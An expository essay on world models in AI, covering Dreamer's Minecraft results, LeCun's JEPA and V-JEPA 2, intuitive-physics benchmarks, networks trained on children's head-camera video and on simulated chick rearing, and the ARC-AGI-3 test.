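Dreamer did better than specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground. Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first one, while an expert takes 20 to 30 minutes. Dreamer took about 500 times as long, but the expert has played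 before and already knows what the tools do. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that even a trained Dreamer solves the task only occasionally, perhaps because its memory doesn't last long enough.

Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model on recorded play, then taught the agent to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards, and finally let it practise inside the model. It outperformed an earlier agent that had learned from a hundred times as much recorded play. This approach could matter most for robots, since a half-trained robot can break things or hurt someone.

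Dreamer 4 learned from the recordings what DreamerV3 had to discover on its own, such as which activities are worth trying. Most of the recordings did not need to include the player's key presses. The model can learn what usually happens from video alone, and it needs only a small amount of video with recorded actions to learn what the player's actions change.

Hafner and colleagues also built in the restriction that the world model's predictions can't depend directly on the current task, although the part of the network that receives the task can use the predictions. In recordings, players who are looking for diamonds find more of them than other players do. A model given the task might therefore predict a diamond because the player wants one, rather than because the player has dug in the right place. The restriction builds in the assumption that wanting something doesn't make it appear,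 but it doesn't build in any facts about stone or diamonds.

### Predicting codes instead of images

Yann LeCun proposed a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It has separate modules for perception, memory, action and world modeling, plus a "cost" module that measures how badly the system is doing. Engineers fix part of the cost module in advance, like hunger or pain, while the world model learns its content from observation. This resembles Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which drives are innate and the cortex learns from scratch.

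LeCun argues that a world model shouldn't try to predict every pixel because, as *GURU* (2026) summarises his reasoning, doing so uses capacity on details that don't matter for planning, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Predicting pixels can also give impossible images when the outcome is uncertain. If the corridor robot tries to move right from cell 2, it reaches cell 3 four times out of five and otherwise stays where it is. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error shows a strong image of the robot in cell 3 and a faint one in cell 2, although the robot is never in both. Models that sample one possible outcome, as Dreamer's do, avoid this blending, so the argument about capacity is more general.

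In a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, one encoder turns the present image into a code, and a second encoder, often a copy of the first, does the same for the next image. A predictor then predicts the second code from the first and, in some versions, the action. Training reduces the gap between the predicted code and the actual one, and no decoder rebuilds an image. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that the predictor can also take an extra variable whose different values give different possible futures.

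With this design, the predictor is always right if the encoder gives every image the same code, but the codes are then useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) describes this failure, which is known as *collapse*. Dreamer is less prone to it because its decoder couldn't rebuild different images from the same code. JEPAs have no decoder, so they need another safeguard, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes two. VICReg penalises codes that vary too little or whose parts duplicate one another, and LeJEPA pushes the codes towards a bell-shaped spread that is equally wide in every direction.

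Suppose the encoder gives each corridor cell a single number. A simple version of VICReg's variance penalty is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the standard deviation of these numbers. If all five cells get 0, the prediction error is zero but the penalty is 1. If the cells get −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the penalty is 0, so training does not favor merging the cells.

The codes can still vary in an unhelpful way. If each training video comes from a corridor with different wallpaper, the encoder could record the wallpaper and ignore the robot. Its codes would differ between videos but be easy to predict within each one, because the wallpaper never moves. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Vlad Sobal, LeCun and colleagues reported a failure of this kind when the background stayed fixed. So even a design meant to discard irrelevant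 detail can keep the wrong detail, and it needs some signal of which details matter. The robot's actions could provide that signal, since they move the robot but not the wallpaper. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), an analysis of JEPAs in physical planning found that conditioning on actions and predicting codes instead of pixels were both key to success.

### From internet video to a robot arm

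*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a large test of LeCun's design at Meta. Mahmoud Assran and colleagues trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained the system to predict the codes of the hidden parts. The target codes came from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which is another safeguard against collapse. They then fixed the encoder's weights and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements.

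To use the model, an experimenter gives the robot a picture of the goal. The system runs many short sequences of movements through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted code is closest to the code of the goal picture. The robot makes the first movement, and the system plans again from the new camera image. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, robots picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of trials, depending on the object. The system did much better than Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations.

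The engineers had to design the planning method, the measure of success and the predictor's place in the system, but not the physics of cups and tables. The tasks were simple, however, and for picking and placing, the experimenters supplied pictures of intermediate stages as well as the final goal. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs) in Paris the next month. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report on a talk he gave in July 2026, describes his view that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

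LeCun has supported this claim in earlier talks with an estimate. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, for a total of 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each, roughly the amount a large language model is trained on. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since each moment of vision is nearly identical to the last, while writers usually leave out what everyone can see. LeCun replies that this redundancy is what lets a learner find structure. A stronger objection is that children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn a great deal about objects and people.

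He also argues that errors accumulate. If a language model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, and nothing can repair a mistake, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01 and n = 500, that is less than 1%. The formula is right if mistakes can't be repaired, but models that write out their reasoning can notice and correct them. The same arithmetic would apply to a JEPA that made long chains of predictions without checking them against the world.

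AMI Labs has raised about a billion dollars and doesn't expect to have a product to sell for around five years, so it is too early to judge the company by its results. Its first partner is Nabla, which makes software for medical notes. LeCun also continues to co-write papers on the architecture, such as *LeWorldModel* (2026), which trains a JEPA directly from pixels. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) builds on that system.

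### Does a network need to be told about objects?

Every system so far either had to find objects for itself or, like AlphaZero, worked in a world whose objects the programmers had listed. In *Intuitive Physics Learning in a Deep-Learning Model Inspired by Developmental Psychology* (2022), Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a network learns physics better when it is given the objects. They gave their system, PLATO, no laws of motion, but they did give it a mask marking each object's pixels in every video frame. PLATO kept track of which object was which. One part of it compressed each object into its own code, and another predicted how the codes would change.

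They tested PLATO much as psychologists test infants, using pairs of short animations, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one. They measured the network's prediction error instead of looking time. The error was higher for the impossible events in all five categories, which included objects that vanished or passed through each other, and this difference appeared after as little as 28 hours of training video. Networks that compressed the whole image into one code, rather than representing objects separately, did much worse even with the same training videos.

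Piloto and colleagues had good evidence that object structure helped their kind of network, but V-JEPA later detected physically impossible events without it. Quentin Garrido and colleagues, in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), gave Meta's first V-JEPA model pairs of possible and impossible videos. They measured surprise as the gap between the predicted codes and the actual ones. On the IntPhys benchmark, V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The multimodal language models they tested and a model that predicted pixels were close to chance. Even versions of V-JEPA trained on a week of unique video did better than chance.

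Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. But V-JEPA scored much lower on other benchmarks, with 66% on one and 62% on another. It handled object permanence well but had trouble with collisions and with events that depended on something it had seen earlier. The comparison with language models is partly unfair, because those models had to answer in words while V-JEPA only had to produce a larger error.

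*IntPhys 2* (2025), by Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta, is a later, harder test that uses more realistic scenes to check whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and not pass through one another. People were almost always right, while most of the models, including the video predictors, were at or near chance. V-JEPA's 98% therefore seems to reflect ability in simple scenes more than a general grasp of solid objects. PLATO's results don't show that built-in objects would solve the harder test either, since someone would first have to supply accurate masks for cluttered, realistic video.

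### What each side expected

The systems differ in how much their designers supplied, from most to least:

| System | How it gets its transitions | Other structure supplied | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Programmers wrote them | Tree search, board grids | Which moves are promising and who is winning |
| PLATO | Learned | A mask and an identity for every object | How objects move and affect one another |
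| MuZero | Learned, as far as they affect the score | Tree search, board grids, legal moves in the present position | A model to search with, and judgement |
| Dreamer | Learned | Separate model, actor and critic; recordings of play for Dreamer 4 | What actions change, and how to act |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned | Prediction of codes, a planning method, pictures of goals | How scenes change and what the arm's movements do |
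| General language model | No component for them | A transformer, next-token prediction, text by people | Language, and perhaps an implicit world model |

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman propose that a system should start with intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, which they call "start-up software". They expect a system without it to need far more experience than a person and to cope badly when the goal changes. Marcus notes that they avoid saying whether the start-up software has to be innate, though it resembles his own list of ten starting points, which includes objects, paths and causes.

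Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game about building an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After 924 hours of play, a DeepMind network scored less than a tenth as much as a person with about two hours' practice. Later systems closed much of this gap without any start-up software. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that EfficientZero, a version of MuZero, beat human testers on the median of 26 Atari games after only two hours of play on each. On Frostbite, however, it still scored far below the human tester. EfficientZero also had to learn each game separately, so its results are little evidence of whether a system can use what it learns about ice in one game when it plays another.

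Richard Sutton made the opposite forecast in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and vision that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later holds back progress. Methods that use increasing computing power, above all search and learning, eventually overtake approaches that rely on human knowledge. He wants researchers to stop building in their ideas about space and objects, and to build in only methods that can discover such things.

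Sutton would have predicted both the step from AlphaZero to MuZero and V-JEPA's success on IntPhys without PLATO's masks. But he and Marcus can both cite AlphaZero as support, because Marcus counts tree search as innate structure, while Sutton counts it as one of the two general methods that win. Sutton's forecast depends on data as well as computing power. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself in a day, but a robot arm can't make millions of attempts to lift a cup, so built-in structure may stay useful for longer in robotics.

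LeCun holds a middle position. He wants engineers to design a component for the world model, but in a 2017 debate with Marcus he said that none of the ten items on Marcus's list had to be innate. Marcus replied that convolution, LeCun's best-known contribution, is also built-in knowledge. LeCun expects systems that predict in an abstract space to understand the physical world better than those that predict pixels or words. The original IntPhys and robot arm results support this view. The *IntPhys 2* results don't, because most models of every kind did badly. Dreamer 4 doesn't support it either, because its codes come from a network trained to reconstruct images.

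Large general models without a designed world-model component are the hardest cases for both LeCun and Lake's group. Zhu thinks next-token prediction may teach these models what actions lead to, and adds that it can teach other kinds of prediction too. If a text mentions a broken glass and then explains that somebody pushed it off a table, predicting the explanation is practice at inferring which action caused a result. If a story starts with what someone wants, predicting the next sentence is practice at choosing an action. The same training therefore covers the jobs that Dreamer's engineers divided among separate parts.

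These language models can already reason, use tools and solve problems interactively, and their progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is hard to reconcile with the view that they only repeat text. Their success supports Sutton against the view that such abilities require a designed world model. It is weaker evidence that a designed world model has no advantages, because the models learned from an enormous amount of text by people who already knew how the world works, including what happens when a glass falls off a table.

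It is also unclear whether an implicit model is good enough to use as a simulator. Chu and colleagues describe a growing dispute over whether large generative models simulate the world or merely produce plausible scenes. They suggest checking whether a model can predict several steps ahead, respond correctly when someone changes an action, obey the constraints of its world and improve an agent's decisions. Hafner and colleagues found that video models such as Google's Genie 3, which generate varied worlds that a user can move through, still struggle with the precise physics of objects. That limits their use for training agents, since an agent that practises in a faulty world will learn to exploit its faults.

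A separate world model also has practical advantages, whether or not it makes a system more capable. Engineers can run it forward on its own, compare its predictions with what happens, and reject a plan before a robot carries it out. They can also give the robot a picture of a new goal without retraining it. With a general language model, researchers have to look for such predictions by probing and editing the model, or ask it and hope that its answer matches how it will act.

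## Can a network learn what a child learns from a child's experience?

V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video before it moved a robot arm, and language models train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their success is little evidence of what a network could learn from the experience of one child or one chick. Researchers can test this by limiting a network's training data to roughly what a young animal sees or hears. If the network learns to do what the animal does, the ability can be learned from that experience without innate knowledge of the subject. If it fails, the animal may have inherited something the network lacks. But the network may also learn less effectively, or the training data may leave out what the animal gets from touch, movement or other people.

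### How much a child hears and sees

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much the people around them talk. The code for its graph, posted in 2024 as *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"*, adds 250,000 words of reading a week to the higher figure from the age of five, which puts a ten-year-old's total between 12 million and 185 million words. The upper end is generous, because 250,000 words is two or three novels, and few six-year-olds read that much in a week.

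| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Ten-year-old, lower estimate | 12 million |
| Ten-year-old, upper estimate | 185 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | about 1 trillion |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion |
| Recent language models | tens of trillions |

Llama 3 was therefore trained on about 80,000 times as much language as the upper estimate for the child, and more than a million times as much as the lower one. Frank offers three explanations for the gap, which could all be partly right. Evolution may have given children a head start. Children also see, touch and taste the things that people talk about. Much of what they hear is simple conversation that they take part in, while a model gets a fixed set of text. He adds that the comparison may be unfair, because psychologists give children easy tasks with plenty of help, while models face hard reasoning problems.

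One way to investigate the gap is to train models on about as much language as a child hears. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge competition train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, which The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes as close to what a child hears by the age of 13. The organisers reported that the best entries of 2023 did better on tests of grammar and language understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. Those tests cover only part of what a child can do with language. Frank points out that even a child who hears little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school, whereas models trained on so little text couldn't learn new tasks from their context window when he was writing.

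Sight provides far more data than speech. LeCun estimates that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by its fourth birthday, which is close to the roughly 14,600 hours that ten waking hours a day would give. But by his figures, a child who looks at a table for ten seconds receives 20 megabytes of visual data, and nearly all of it repeats what arrived in the first moment.

### Cameras on children's heads

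Many attempts to train networks on a child's experience have used SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children who wore head-mounted cameras for an hour or two a week between about 6 and 32 months of age. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) used about 500 hours of this video, including 221 hours from one child, known as S. They trained their networks without labels and used labelled frames only to test them. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), which trains on 194 hours of S's video, describes that test set as 58,000 frames in 26 categories.

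Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues added words to the training data in *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024). According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024), they used more than 60 hours of video recorded when S was 6 to 25 months old, with about a quarter of a million spoken words, counting repeats. They trained the network to give similar codes to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to frames and words from different moments. When the researchers gave the network a word and four frames from S's video, it picked the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of unfamiliar objects on a plain background, it was right only about 35% of the time.

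Lake concluded that it seems possible to get further "with just learning than commonly thought". The results support this for a few dozen common nouns. But the network learned from written transcripts, so people had already picked out the words from the stream of sound. Its weaker result on unfamiliar objects also suggests that much of what it learned was specific to S's home.

In *Learning High-Level Visual Representations from a Child's Perspective Without Strong Inductive Biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake returned to vision alone. Networks trained on 200 hours of video from one child did about 70% as well, on average, as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Other networks, trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, got an object's rough outline, texture and colour right but not its finer details. Results were similar for networks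 trained on video from the other two children.

Researchers usually measure what such a network has learned by training a small classifier on labelled examples of each task. This method can show that the network contains certain information, but it doesn't explain how a child could use that information, because no child learns to see depth from thousands of labelled pictures.

### Predicting a frame from a tenth of it

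Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, use no labels at either stage. Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) learns from pairs of video frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. The researchers divide each frame into 1,024 square patches. They give the network the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second frame's patches, and train it to predict the remaining patches. Gradient descent reduces the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the real ones.

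Suppose the first frame shows a red cup beside a blue plate, and a hand then slides the cup to the right. The visible tenth of the second frame includes a bit of red further to the right than before. These few patches show far too little of the cup to reveal what it looks like, so the network has to take its appearance from the first frame and use the patches mainly to work out where things moved. To do well, it must also learn which parts of a scene move together, because it has to use a patch of the handle to predict where the rest of the cup goes.

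In 100 internet clips, showing 1% of the second frame's patches reduced the error on the patches still hidden by 65%, compared with showing none. Showing 10% reduced it by 90%. These results give a rough idea of how redundant video is and how much LeCun's byte count overstates the new information in each moment.

ZWM isn't quite a transition function in the usual sense, because its training data include no record of actions, such as the child turning her head or reaching for a cup. Aw and colleagues treat the visible patches as stand-ins for actions, so the network predicts what else would change if part of the scene moved to a given place. This goes beyond passive prediction, since a researcher can move a patch to a place where it never went in the video. But an agent would need more than this to choose between reaching and waiting.

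### Answers from small changes

After training, the researchers fix the network's weights. They then make a small change to its input, run it with and without the change, and compare the two predictions. They use this method for four tasks:

- **Motion.** To find where a point went, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame. The place where the two predictions of the second frame differ most is where the network has carried the dot.
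- **Depth.** They use views from a left and a right camera as the two frames, and track points between them in the same way. Nearer points shift more. The network trained on video from single cameras, but a small sideways movement of the head changes the view in much the same way.
- **Objects.** They take a single image, move one patch of an object to a new place and let the network predict the rest. Whatever moves along with the patch counts as the object. The corners of the image stay where they were, to indicate that the camera hasn't moved.
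- **Physics.** They take two photographs of a hand and one or two objects on a table, and show the network the first one and where the hand is in the second. The network has to predict what happened to the objects.

The later methods build on the earlier ones. Finding an object, for example, uses the dot method to measure what moved.

### Results from 34 children and from one

The main training data came from BabyView, which *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes as the largest collection of everyday video from infants' own viewpoint. Aw and colleagues used 868 hours from 34 children. Most of the children were between about 5 months and 3 years old, though about 100 hours came from older children in a preschool. They trained two versions of the network, which they call BabyZWM, one with 170 million weights and one with a billion. For comparison, they trained the same design on about 7,000 hours of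 more varied video.

| Task | BabyZWM, small and large | Same design, 7,000 hours | Systems trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: points located correctly | 62%, 65% | 71%, 74% | 63% with two frames, 75% with the whole video |
| Depth: farther point identified | 94%, 89% | 98%, 96% | 100% with two views, 88–89% with one |
| Objects: overlap with the true outline (1 is perfect) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.61 | 0.51 (Mask2Former), 0.62 (SAM2) |
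| Physics: prediction closer to what happened than to no change | 94%, 95% | 98%, 100% | none available |

BabyZWM therefore did about as well as several systems trained on large numbers of human labels, though not as well as the best of them. The depth result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was small and BabyZWM was given two views where some of the other systems had one. The physics test had only 100 pairs of photographs, and a prediction could pass if it was roughly right. Still, V-JEPA 2 scored 37% on it after training on the same children's videos, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the versions trained on internet video scored above 90%.

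The stricter experiment used 132 hours of recordings from one child between 9 and 30 months of age. The network did about as well on most tasks as the one trained on recordings from all 34 children. Aw and colleagues also trained versions with a single pass through the clips in order of the child's age, shuffling the clips only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Training in a fixed order risks catastrophic forgetting, but these versions performed about as well as the others.

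At ten waking hours a day, the 132 hours of recordings cover less than two weeks of a child's life. But they were spread over 21 months, so they show more variety than two consecutive weeks would. They also start at nine months of age, long after infants begin to expect objects to be solid. Video from only the first four months, when a child sees less sharply and can't yet crawl, would more closely match what infants have experienced by then.

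The order in which the abilities appeared is harder to interpret. The smaller BabyZWM reached 80% of its eventual improvement on the depth test after 5% of its training, on physics after 9%, on motion after 17% and on finding objects after 70%. Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is, and that nobody has yet given children and networks matching tests. Their comparison with brains is also suggestive at best. They could use BabyZWM's internal activity to predict recordings from human and monkey visual areas, but the predictions were barely better than those from a V-JEPA 2 model of similar size trained on the same video.

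### What the mask contributes

Hiding most of one frame and none of the other is a design choice, so it belongs with the built-in structure. To see how much it matters, Aw and colleagues trained the smaller network on the same videos but hid an equal share of both frames:

| Share hidden in the first and second frame | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 90% | 62% | 94% | 0.50 |
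| 90% and 90% | 54% | 72% | 0.48 |
| 45% and 45% | 48% | 74% | 0.21 |

The last version is the fairest comparison because it is given the same total number of patches as the standard one. But with 55% of each frame visible, a patch of the second frame can help fill in what things look like as well as where they went. Information about motion is no longer concentrated in a few patches, so moving one patch has a less predictable effect.

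The method of making small changes also contributes. When the researchers used a simpler method on the standard network, matching patches by how similar their internal codes are, accuracy fell from 62% to 53% on motion and from 94% to 87% on depth, and the score for objects fell from 0.50 to 0.42. For objects, however, the whole approach has only a slight advantage over DINOv3, a network that learns to give similar codes to different views of the same image. After training on the same children's videos, DINOv3 scored 0.48 with simple matching, and 0.52 with sharper images. So the asymmetric mask matters most for motion and depth, and a network can learn to find objects from a child's experience in more than one way.

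### Do the readouts bring in content?

Aw and colleagues describe their position as a form of "architectural nativism". In their view, a small scaffold is innate, made up of the architecture, the learning rule and the readouts, which are the programs that turn predictions into answers about depth or objects. Everything the network represents about the world is learned. They think evolution could have wired such readouts into the brain, and that the readouts are compact enough to be encoded in the genome. By contrast, the trained weights of even the smaller network would take up 340 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, nearly half of what the human genome can hold.

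The readouts are the weakest part of this argument because people designed them with particular answers in mind. Aw and colleagues reply that a readout is an instruction, like a request typed into a language model, and contains no examples of correct answers. They add that every system needs some instruction, including those that match patches by similarity.

But an instruction can contain a lot of knowledge. The readout for objects treats whatever moves together as one thing, which is close to the principle that Kellman and Spelke found in four-month-olds. The test it was scored on, SpelkeBench, also defines objects as separate physical things with boundaries. The readout for depth builds in the geometric fact that nearer points shift more between two views. A baby born with these two programs would have structure tied to particular subjects, which a moderate empiricist such as Buckner would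 want to avoid. Spelke could reasonably call the object program core knowledge.

The readouts contain no information about which parts of a scene will move together. The object readout scored 0.50 with the standard network and 0.21 with the version that hid 45% of both frames, so most of its success depends on what the network has learned. The physics readout is even more neutral. It gives the network the hand's new position and a few fixed patches at the border, then compares the whole predicted picture with the real one. It doesn't specify that a pushed cup will push its neighbour. The physics result is therefore the paper's best evidence for learned content, while the object result is best read as learned content plus a built-in definition of what to look for.

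It would help to know whether a network could learn the readouts too. Aw and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that a child may construct them when needed. A robot rewarded for picking things up, for example, might learn to work out what will move with a handle when it pulls on it.

ZWM also lacks object permanence, the ability with the strongest evidence of being innate. It receives only two frames, less than half a second apart, so it can't keep track of a toy that went behind a cushion, and the researchers didn't test it for object permanence. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that chicks pass such tests even when raised without ever seeing one object hide another. ZWM makes only one prediction for each pair of frames, so its predicted images blur when the outcome is uncertain, which makes long chains of predictions unreliable.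 Aw and colleagues are working on a version that takes more frames and predicts a range of outcomes.

### Networks in the chick's chamber

A camera on a child's head records only a sample of what the child sees, but researchers can reproduce the whole visual world of a chick raised in a controlled chamber. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raised 35 chicks in chambers with screens for walls. The only object each chick saw during its first week was a virtual shape turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks could recognise the shape from 11 new viewpoint ranges. This is hard because turning the shape can change the image more than replacing it with a different shape does.

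To train networks on the same world, Pandey, Wood and Wood built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine for *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). A simulated animal moved around in it, turned its head and recorded 80,000 small images for each of the four conditions in which chicks had grown up. They chose transformers because these don't share weights across positions the way standard image-recognition networks do, so they start with less built-in structure for vision. They trained the networks to give similar codes to images that came within 300 milliseconds of one another and different codes to the rest. This builds in the assumption that the world usually changes little from one moment to the next.

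All of these transformers recognised the shape from new viewpoints at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the others. Networks that had seen more images did better, and larger networks needed no more images than smaller ones. A standard image-recognition network with the same objective outperformed the transformers by 7.3%. Shared weights may therefore help, but they aren't necessary.

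The networks trained on 80,000 images, which amount to just over two hours of looking at ten images a second, but they went through them 100 times, for a total of 8 million. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's visual system could learn from about 430,000 images in its first day, or 3 million in a week. On this rough count, the networks' total is less than three times the chick's, so networks don't seem to need vastly more data than animals for this task, contrary to the popular view.

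The scoring favoured the networks, however. To get an answer from each network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images of both shapes, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the twelfth. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one shape from one range. When the classifier was trained on a single range, the networks still did about as well as the chicks, and without any labels they did better than chance. These two harder tests matter most, and the result without labels is much weaker than matching the chicks.

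The same laboratory's later study, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, compared mistakes as well as overall scores. Networks that used the order of images in time tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks. This is better evidence that the two learn in similar ways than similar overall scores would be, because many methods could reach the same average score, but fewer would fail on the same viewpoints.

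### Learnable is not the same as learned

The experiments with children's video and simulated chambers make it hard to argue that a learner needs innate knowledge of objects to recognise them from new angles, judge depth or predict that a pushed cup will move its neighbour. Networks that start with random weights can learn these abilities, or most of what they need for them, from similar experience. Nativists have often argued that a newborn's experience is too poor to learn from, and that argument is now much weaker for these abilities.

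Even if a network can learn an ability from experience, animals may not acquire it that way. With enough video of digging mice, a network could probably learn to predict the shape of an oldfield mouse's burrow. Yet oldfield pups can dig an escape tunnel without a parent to copy. Evolution may build in an ability that an animal could have learned, especially if the animal needs it before it has time to learn it.

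Inherited preferences may also have shaped the children's videos, because a child chooses where to look and the camera on her head follows. *EgoBabyVLM* cites earlier recordings in which infants' views changed with age from mostly faces to mostly hands. If an inherited interest in faces and hands influenced what the camera recorded, then ZWM benefited from that interest without having it. This objection applies less to the chick experiments, where the simulated animal covered the range of views available in the chamber. But Pandey and colleagues note that their networks learned from images in a fixed order, while a real chick decides where to go and so partly determines what it learns from.

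A better way to compare networks with animals is to give both the same misleading experience. The chicks raised among teleporting objects still behaved as if hidden objects stay put. Researchers could train a network with enough memory on the same scenes and then give it the same tests. If the network learned to predict teleporting, its learning method would lack something the chicks have. If it still expected objects to stay where they disappeared, that expectation might come from a general preference for gradual change, such as the one in Pandey and colleagues' training objective. The chicks might then not need innate knowledge of objects to resist thousands of contrary examples.

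## Can a trained model match the one a person builds over years?

By adulthood, a person has spent decades building a broad world model. The same person can predict that milk on a hot stove will boil over, that a joke will amuse one colleague and offend another, and that the bus will be late in the snow. Much of this knowledge is causal. For example, people know that turning a barometer's needle won't improve the weather. They also act on their knowledge and revise it daily, so someone who finds a bridge closed on Monday takes another route on Tuesday. But a person's model has more gaps than the person notices, which matters when researchers use it as the standard for machines.

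### Errors in the human model

In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980), Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed students drawings of curved tubes lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it shot out of one. The ball goes straight, in the direction it was moving when it left the tube, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. Many students, including some who had studied physics, drew a curve, as if the ball would keep curving.

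People do better when they see the ball move. Mary Kaiser and colleagues reported in 1985 that people who watched animations of the possible paths mostly picked the straight path. In 1986, Kaiser and colleagues reported that people make fewer mistakes about water leaving a curled hose, which they have often seen. So a person seems to have several partial models of motion, and the one used to reason about a drawing can contradict the one used to watch something move.

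People also overestimate what they know. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. Their ratings fell after they tried to write step-by-step explanations of some of the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who flushes a toilet knows that pressing the handle empties the bowl, and mistakes this for a model of the mechanism. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as capital cities and for procedures such as baking biscuits.

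Human maps can be incoherent too. William Warren and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in Virtual Space*, had people walk through a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" that moved them elsewhere in it and turned them round. No flat map could fit such a place, yet hardly anyone noticed. When asked to take shortcuts to remembered objects, people set off in directions that made sense only with the wormholes. The taxi network's map of Manhattan was also impossible, but the comparison isn't quite fair to people, because the maze they walked through was itself impossible.

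Some human skills may hardly need a model. McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser argued in 1995 that a baseball fielder catches a high ball by running so that it seems to follow a straight line against the background. This takes the fielder to the right place without calculating where the ball will land, much as one of Brooks's robots might get there. So a machine could match a person without one accurate simulator of everything, but it would have to learn new things quickly, keep what it learns and cope with the physical world.

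### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that uses 135 small games to measure how quickly a player can learn an unfamiliar world by acting in it. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and acts using at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. To stop players from winning by luck, the designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

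The designers also tried to limit what a player needs to know in advance to Spelke's core knowledge, plus gravity and momentum. Players are expected to know that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and outsides, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". If this works, a score depends mainly on how fast a player can build a model of a new place from knowledge that all players share.

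The score for each level depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. In practice the testers usually stop a model at five times the human median, where finishing the level would earn 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game of six levels the weights run from 1 to 6, so a system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. Time spent reasoning doesn't affect the score, even if a model reasons for an hour before it presses a key, so the test measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it uses.

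Most of the games are private. ARC Prize tests companies' models on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones.

| Model | Date (2026) | Games | Memory between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Semi-private | Common set-up | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Semi-private | Common set-up | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | Common set-up | 13.3% |
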